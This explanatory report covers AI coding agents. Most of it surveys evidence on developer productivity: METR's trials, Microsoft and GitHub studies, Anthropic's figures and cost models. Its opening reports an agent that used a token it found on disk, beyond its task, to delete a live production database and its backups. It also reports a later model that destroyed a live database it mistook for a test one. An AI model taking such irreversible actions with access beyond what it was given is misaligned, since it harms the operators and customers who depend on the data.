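The second case involved more companies. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which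 hosted PocketOS's data, but the volume held the live database.

The agent used an access token it had found on disk. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the token was meant for managing web domains but could also delete live data. Railway's interface ran the delete command without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were on the same volume.

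An access token that worked only for domains could have prevented the deletion, as could a sandbox that kept the token out of the agent's reach or a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything. A backup stored elsewhere wouldn't have stopped the deletion but would have made it far less serious. A token budget or a pause button wouldn't have helped.

Crane blamed the vendors. He put more weight on the systems around the model than on the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Many people online blamed Crane instead, as Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, emphasizes guardrails. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, Railway recovered the data and changed the interface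 that agents use so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours, as was already the case on its website.

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such accidents are failures of tools, not agents. Madden writes for a company that sells database tools, but the PocketOS case partly supports the argument, because a tired employee with the same token could have made the same mistake. That possibility doesn't excuse the agent, which had no good reason to delete a volume it hadn't identified. The problem has continued with newer models. Antipov reported in July 2026, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

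Responsibility for the PocketOS deletion is best divided by what each party could have done to prevent it. Railway could have issued tokens with narrower permissions and delayed the deletion. Crane's company could have kept the token away from the agent and stored a backup elsewhere. Cursor and Anthropic could have made the agent more likely to stop and ask. The rental firms could not have done any of this, but the 30 hours of disruption affected them too.

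## Measured effects on developers' output

Planning, checking and reviewing take time, so an agent can write code much faster than a person without making that person more productive. Estimates of the net effect range from a 19% slowdown to tasks done 13 times as fast, partly because researchers measure productivity differently. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 markers of productivity, of which a typical study uses only five.

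### METR's two randomised trials

Randomised trials are the strongest evidence, because chance decides when a developer uses AI. METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*.

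Most of the developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that predate the improvement of November 2025. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how today's agents affect output. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a good reason to be wary of surveys.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. The results, published in February 2026, cover 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

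| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speedup. But METR calls the results unreliable mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

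A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them by 5% and the other three by 80%, so the total falls from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants also didn't finish all the tasks for which METR forbade AI, and one finished none of them. Others said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, which a measure of time doesn't capture.

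The hours a developer spends on a task have become hard to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and spend the next 40 minutes on something unrelated. Counting those minutes towards the agent's task makes AI look slow, but excluding them requires the developer to remember exactly when each piece of work began and ended. Few people could do that accurately with three agents running.

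METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up more than its estimates show, but considers the data "only very weak evidence" for how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving before they knew whether they could use AI. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, which makes the tasks missing from the data more worrying, because no reanalysis can recover them.

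Researchers can avoid withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task, as Balepur and colleagues did with their noughts-and-crosses game. But results from building a small program that nobody will maintain are weak evidence about developers' everyday work.

### A model withdrawn for 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June a US export control directive cut off every customer until 1 July, which created a natural experiment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used the model during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Most of the 297 went back to using Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real programming problems, Fable 5 beats that model by 10.8 points.

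Because the government chose the dates, developers couldn't save the stronger model for their hardest or busiest weeks. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, Hua found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

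The merge rate can't by itself support Hua's conclusion that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work, because it had almost no room to rise. Before they upgraded, developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the period around the suspension, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in these projects therefore mostly means the author was satisfied. If a new model wrote the same change in half the time, or more cleanly, the merge rate would stay the same.

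The weekly count has no such ceiling, and based on it, a single upgrade is unlikely to produce a gain of much more than 10%, at least in the week after it. Hua suspects that developers mostly gave agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model would help mainly with longer or harder tasks, which the study doesn't separate from the rest. The study also compares one strong model with another, so it can't measure how much developers gain from having an agent at all.

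### More merged changes at Microsoft

Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents in early 2026 is better evidence on that question. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses records of who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI and how many pull requests each engineer merged. For engineers using either tool in the week of 5 January, it estimates how many pull requests they would have merged without it. The estimate is based on engineers who never adopted either tool, whose output could be used to predict the adopters' output over the previous 15 months.

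Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and got −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, the gain had disappeared by the third month.

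Engineers who tried the tools in the first week may have been unusually keen, or about to start a busy project. The test with a false start date rules out a difference that already existed in the autumn, but not one that began in January. Everyone at Microsoft could already use Copilot in their editors, so the 24% gain comes from adding command-line agents to existing AI tools.

The same engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. The researchers treat this as an association rather than an effect. People may use an agent more in weeks when they have many small changes to make, so heavier use might not bring everyone a 50% gain.

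They also report a larger gain in weeks with Copilot CLI (25%) than in weeks with Claude Code (11%). This comparison is a poor basis for choosing a product because different people had access to each tool, and because all three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this connection.

Schulz reports a larger gain in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published on Cursor's own website. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users and found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Because Cursor changed the default for everyone, the result depends less on which developers were eager to try agents. But these companies had already chosen to use Cursor, and merged pull requests range in size from a corrected spelling mistake to a new payment system.

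The developers mostly made direct requests. According to LeadDev, they asked the agent to write code in nearly two-thirds of the first messages, and in others they asked it to explain errors, interpret existing code or draw up a plan.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption may have been using AI privately.

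The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged version of a program with its own version number.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The researchers also measured autonomous agents, which take a task, work alone and return a pull request. These agents' commits added another 34% to developers' earlier output. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by about 180% and releases by only 30%. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because the researchers couldn't isolate any effect of autonomous agents on releases and counted it as zero.

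Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$. If people put the same effort as before into the next stage, its output grows by a factor

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how heavily the next stage depends on the previous one, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate that $\sigma$ is 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $\theta$ is one half, an illustrative value, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. The real limit is less strict because people can shift their time from writing to reviewing,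 which the formula leaves out. But the formula shows why agents that write ever more code may hardly increase what a team delivers if reviewing takes as much effort as before.

Some of the gap between the growth in lines of code and the growth in releases may come from the way agents write. If an agent uses 50 lines where a person would use 20, the line count rises without any more getting done, so releases can lag behind even without a bottleneck. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers tested for this with Docker, a common software-packaging tool unrelated to AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far below the 109% for interactive agents, but large enough that a small part of the gain with agents may be unrelated to AI.

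### Models estimating the hours saved

Counting pieces of work gives a spelling correction the same weight as a week's work, so some researchers ask a language model to estimate how long each piece would have taken without AI.

Epoch AI estimated the daily output of 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It gave three models a description of each merged pull request and a sample of its changes, and each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to produce the same result alone. Epoch divided the middle estimate equally among the days on which the contributor had saved changes for that pull request, then added up each person's hours for each day. If a contributor started and finished three pull requests on Monday, with middle estimates of 11, 9 and 6 hours, Monday counts as 26 hours of work.

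| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 24 estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 8.2% |

The 2% baseline for the rise to 8% covers only two days in the spring of 2025. The later increase is better supported, because the share was around 1% in the second half of 2025 and then rose sharply in both quarters of 2026.

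Epoch stresses that these hours are only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. For example, a developer might let an agent make a colourful dashboard that would take 12 hours by hand. This adds 12 hours to the estimate, even though without the agent the developer would have made do with a simple table.

The models' estimates of the hours may also be wrong. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The method also assigns the work to the dates when changes were saved, so if an engineer thinks about a change for three days and saves it all on Thursday, Thursday gets the whole estimate. A growing habit of saving large changes at once could therefore produce some of the rise.

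METR had tried a related method on its own staff. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven people produced in January 2026, had a model estimate how long the successful work would have taken without AI, and divided that estimate by the time each person had spent. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as a soft upper bound. It had only 34 human estimates to check the model against, and the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three, usually too high.

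The factors also apply only to work people did with Claude Code. METR gives the example of someone who codes with it for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings. That eight-hour day covers work that would otherwise have taken 20 hours, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times, not four.

The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This may mean working in parallel saves a lot of time, or that people use spare agents for work that matters less. METR gave participants one task at a time in its own trials, and now thinks trials should let them work on several at once.

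This method would exaggerate the gain from a standing goal even more. METR counted a person as working during any ten-minute window in which they typed a message. A developer who typed a goal at 18:00 and returned the next morning would be counted as working for ten minutes, even if they had spent the afternoon planning the goal. If a model estimated the result at ten hours of work, the factor would be 60. Counting three hours of planning and two of review would reduce the factor to about two.

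### What developers report about themselves

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median respondent also reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

METR doubts the true gains are this large, partly because developers in its early-2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged that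 both had overstated their gains.

Self-reported time savings can also fall while the technology improves. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Agents almost certainly didn't become less useful over that year. Respondents may have started to subtract the time they spend correcting AI output, or to compare today's tools with last year's instead of with no AI, or the survey may have reached different people.

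### Delivery speed and failures across companies

Company-wide figures come closest to what an employer wants to know, but they rarely include a comparison group. Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of changes they merge each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify attributes the growth to AI, but hiring or splitting work into smaller changes would also raise the count. The company responded to the growth by reviewing its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to undo bad releases.

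Elsewhere, more merged changes have not always meant faster delivery. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI, in which merged pull requests rose by 98% while company-wide delivery measures stayed flat. The testing company CircleCI found a similar pattern in more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Work on separate branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, but most teams still weren't shipping any faster (Confident Commit, 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). Both companies sell products for managing this kind of problem.

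CircleCI reported that the success rate of tests on main branches had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Teams may have learned to check agents' work better, or the agents may have improved.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has linked AI to both faster and less stable delivery. In the June and July survey for its 2025 annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Google, 2025), 95% of respondents relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. Google Cloud (2025) reports from the same research that teams that used AI more still had less stable delivery, and attributes this to weak testing and slow feedback, which let a larger volume of changes cause problems. This fits the other evidence, but a survey can't prove that AI caused the instability.

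DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment in AI describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). A company that evaluates its new agents after six weeks might therefore reject a useful tool. Vendors could use the same pattern to excuse any disappointing result in the first quarter.

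*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) highlights the report's finding that incidents rose 242% per pull request and nearly 60% per month. The two figures can't describe the same teams unless the averages weight those teams very differently. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while total incidents rose by nearly 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the report also associates AI with more work per team. The 242% figure is therefore hard to interpret.

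The report's financial model uses a milder assumption, that the share of changes causing a failure rises from 5% to 6%. Suppose a team delivers 100 changes a month, of which 5 fail. If it then delivers 24% more changes, like the adopters at Microsoft, and 6% of the new total fail, working changes rise by 23%, from 95 to about 117, and failures rise by 49%, from 5 to 7.4. Whether the extra working changes justify the extra failures depends on how serious the failures are, since an online shop can tolerate a few more misplaced buttons but not a few more days when customers can't pay.

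### How little of this covers standing goals

Most of these studies observed developers who gave an agent one request at a time, and nearly all the data with a comparison group predate the goal commands. Microsoft's data end on 29 April 2026, the day before OpenAI added `/goal` to Codex. A senior engineer at Microsoft described sending an agent five to ten clarifications per assignment, 10 to 15 minutes apart, so the agent worked alone for minutes at a time rather than overnight.

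| Source | Period of the data | Does it cover standing goals? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, both trials | February to June 2025, and from August 2025 | No |
| Schulz, on Sarkar's study | 2025 | No, mostly direct requests |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to March 2026 | No, but it includes agents working alone on single tasks |
| METR, transcripts | January 2026 | No, though some people ran several agents |
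| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | October 2024 to April 2026 | No |
| Epoch AI | April 2025 to June 2026 | Possibly in the last weeks, but not separately |
| Hua | November 2025 to October 2026 | Possibly, but not separately |
| Confident Commit, on CircleCI | August 2026 | Possibly, but not separately |

The closest substitute is a Jellyfish Research dataset on long turns in Claude Code, which also ends in late April 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns, most of them over an hour, averaged 0.40 commits and 0.18 merged pull requests each. The shortest 90% averaged 0.02 and 0.016. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive.

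The long turns are more productive per turn, with about 20 times as many commits and 11 times as many merged pull requests. But a typical session in the same data lasts one minute, so the long turns probably produced less per minute of running time. That matters much more if the developer is waiting for the agent than if the developer is asleep. More than four-fifths of the long turns ended without a merged pull request that Jellyfish could link to them, although some will have been research or steps in a larger job.

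In Jellyfish's data, long agent turns with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 when a person was active for more than half the time. Developers may step in because the agent is struggling and leave it alone when the job is easy but bulky, such as generating test data, so the gap doesn't measure how much supervision reduces output. Jellyfish also warns that an unsupervised agent might be drifting away from its task.

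A trial of standing goals could not sensibly measure one task at a time, as METR's earlier trials did, because several goals may run at once overnight. METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would let developers run agents in parallel, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part. A company could avoid most refusals by letting everyone keep their agents and randomly choosing which teams may use standing goals. It would then need to count all the hours people spend planning, checking and repairing the work, including repairs made weeks later, because these can take longer than the programming the goal saved.

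## What the extra output is worth and what it costs

Some of the extra changes a developer merges with an agent may be ones nobody wanted enough to make by hand, so merging twice as many changes may not produce twice as much value. To decide whether an agent is worth paying for, a company has to estimate the value of the extra work and subtract what it spent on tokens, supervision and repairs.

### Three measures of uplift

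Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a worker's productivity. METR distinguishes three kinds, because people change what they work on when some tasks become cheaper:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster a person can do the tasks they would have chosen before AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how much faster they can do the tasks they choose now that they have AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how much more their work is worth, when they choose the best mix of tasks with and without AI.

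In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, the work developers used to do in an eight-hour day takes six hours. The work they now do in an eight-hour day would have taken 12 hours without AI.

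$$\text{Old tasks: } \frac{4+4}{4+2} = 1.33 \qquad \text{New tasks: } \frac{4+8}{4+4} = 1.50$$

The uplift is therefore 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones, and the uplift in value is between the two. It can't be lower than 33%, because the engineer could use AI to do a third more of everything in the same eight hours. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, any mix the engineer prefers must be worth at least that much.

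An engineer without AI who worked 12 hours could also write four documents and eight pull requests, or choose a better mix, such as six of each. AI is therefore worth at most as much as 50% more time. The exact figure depends on how well pull requests can replace documents. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, AI raises it from 4 to 5.66, or by 41%.

The measures diverge when AI speeds up one task a lot. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Depending on the measure, the tool made this engineer 1.7 or three times as fast.

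In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the ranking holds for people who know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time where it is most valuable. Real developers can misjudge how much AI helps, as those in METR's first trial did, and METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the ranking. For example, a developer who spends the afternoon on a pointless project because the agent makes it fun could show a large uplift on new tasks while producing less value than before.

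### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would take by hand. Suppose the online shop's developer has an agent build an animated map of orders. This takes 15 minutes of the developer's time instead of ten hours, so the uplift is 40. But the developer never built the map when it would have taken ten hours, so it was presumably worth less than ten hours of their time. If an earlier tool could have cut the time to two hours and the developer still didn't build it, the map was worth less than two hours.

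Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building apps for private use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Earlier tools had also reduced the effort required, but not enough to make the apps worth building. The researchers argue that this person's productivity didn't increase massively, even though work that would once have taken months now took minutes. They suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

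Another way to estimate the value of AI tools is to ask people what they would pay for them. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra work, and because some people named sums larger than their estimated pay.

A task that nobody would have done by hand can still be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to do it, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but customers still ran into far fewer errors.

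### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

According to the same report, published in June 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even the fourfold figure very unlikely, at least if it means AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

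Anthropic also has a commercial interest in looking productive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the report came out a week after the company filed to sell shares to the public.

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much value eight times as much code adds. Kwa starts with the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If $c$ is the amount of code, $o$ the amount of other work, and $\beta$ the share of time that people spent coding before AI, the value of their work is

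$$Y = c^{\beta}\, o^{1-\beta}.$$

If the amount of code grows by a factor $M$ and the other work stays the same, the value grows by a factor

$$U = \frac{(Mc)^{\beta}\, o^{1-\beta}}{c^{\beta}\, o^{1-\beta}} = M^{\beta}.$$

If half of all time is spent coding and the amount of code increases eightfold, value increases by a factor of $U = 8^{0.5} = 2.83$.

Kwa assumed that engineers spent half their time coding before AI because that was roughly the median answer of the people he asked. The estimate falls to 2 if they spent a third of their time coding and rises to 4.3 if they spent 70%.

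### Complements and substitutes

The Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that more code can make up for a lack of other work to a particular degree. Two inputs are complements if extra units of one are of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes if one can largely replace the other, like butter and margarine. Running experiments and interpreting them are complements, because ten new experiments are of little use to an AI researcher who has no time to interpret them.

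Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is 0 for perfect complements, 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case, and higher for closer substitutes. If AI makes each hour of coding $g$ times as productive, Kwa's more general model gives

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \quad \text{and} \quad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

For example, if $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the first equation becomes $U = (g+1)/2$. Putting this and $M = 8$ into the second gives $g^2 = 4g + 4$. Coding is then 4.8 times as fast and the work is worth 2.91 times as much.

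| $\sigma$ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes because engineers adjust how they spend their time. If code and other work are complements, faster coding leads engineers to spend more time on the other work. Merging eight times as much code would then require a huge speedup, which also frees a lot of time. If they are substitutes, engineers spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to reach the same eightfold increase.

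This stability is partly a coincidence, since the effects cancel best when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. If Anthropic's engineers merged 20 times as much code, values of $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2 would give anything from 3.4 to 6.0.

If engineers write no more code than is useful, the model also rules out coding and other work being perfect complements at Anthropic. If they were, engineers who had spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, even if coding became instant, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Someone who believes that other work is the real bottleneck could instead conclude that Anthropic writes far too much code.

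Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for a similar relationship on GitHub. In Kwa's model, that value would mean that coding is about 270 times as fast and takes less than 2% of engineers' time. That isn't believable, so either Anthropic differs from most of GitHub or much of its new code is worth less than the model assumes. This is only a reason for doubt, because the two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing.

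### Wordy and barely useful code

Kwa's basic estimate counts each new line as equal to an old one, but agents often use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough midpoint, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain in value to about 2.1-fold. The trial used much older models, so nobody outside Anthropic knows the right correction.

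Some code also does something new that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. AI probably speeds up writing such low-stakes code more than writing code where a mistake would be serious. Adjusting for this difference, Kwa estimates a gain in value of 2.33 to 2.66 times. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers the estimate to 1.84 to 2.08 times.

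Kwa's best guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Kwa also notes that the model assumes AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling of a single researcher's output plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than eight times. The table shows how much this difference matters in the Cobb–Douglas model when coding takes half of people's time.

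| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Increase in value |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as good as before | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| It is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Rush's assumptions | about 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

Rush's objection is strong because the formula doesn't measure how much of the code is useful. Anthropic could find out by examining samples of its old and new code.

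### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over 11 weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

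The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

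Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

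The assessment measures how fast the models improve, not how productive the engineers are. Progress also depends on computing power, so AI has to more than double the speed of people's work to double the rate of progress. Kwa cites a formula in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and on computing power for the rest. Under this formula, speeding up people's work by a factor of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the rate of progress would take a factor of about 3.5.

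Cotra (2026) arrives at a much higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Because software improvements are only one source of progress, Cotra estimates that they would need to come two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

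These estimates depend heavily on the exponent. If the exponent on labour is 0.55 instead of 0.5, Cotra's range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4. The estimates also describe AI researchers, some of whom use models that nobody else can buy, so the developer at the online shop can learn little from them about what an agent would be worth there.

### The cost of an accepted change

An ordinary team can calculate its costs more easily than Anthropic's uplift. Let $a$ be what the agent costs per attempt, $h$ the hours people spend on each attempt, $w$ the cost of an hour of their time, and $p$ the share of attempts the team accepts. Then

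$$\text{cost per accepted change} = \frac{a + hw}{p}.$$

The team divides by $p$ because accepted changes have to pay for the rejected ones too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs $20 in tokens and takes 45 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, and the team accepts 60% of attempts. Ten attempts cost $950 and produce six accepted changes:

$$\frac{\$20 + 0.75 \times \$100}{0.6} = \$158.$$

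If a developer needs three hours to make the same change by hand, doing so costs $300. The agent is cheaper as long as the team accepts more than 95/300, or about 32%, of its attempts.

| Change to the example | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|
| None | $158 |
| Tokens cost half as much | $142 |
| The developer spends half as much time | $96 |
| The team accepts 80% of attempts | $119 |
| A cheaper model halves the token cost, but the team accepts only 50% | $170 |
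| The agent uses five times as many tokens | $292 |

In this example, developers' time costs almost four times as much as the tokens, so better tests that shorten reviews would save more than a cheaper model. This can change with standing goals, as the last row suggests, because an agent that runs all night uses far more tokens.

The formula assumes that the developer can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, but agents fail at some tasks no matter how often they try. If the developer gives the agent one try at each task and does the failed tasks by hand, the average cost per task is $95 plus 40% of $300, or $215. The break-even point is still 32%, but the saving compared with working by hand falls from 47% to 28%.

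Attempts at a standing goal are fewer and larger. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a run that reads 40 million tokens and writes 2 million costs $400 before any discounts. Seven hours of supervision at $100 an hour brings the total to $1,100. If the job would have taken 40 hours by hand, the agent needs to succeed only 28% of the time to break even. But a team that sets one such goal a month could easily have three failures in a row, so it has more reason to stop a bad run early and save whatever is usable.

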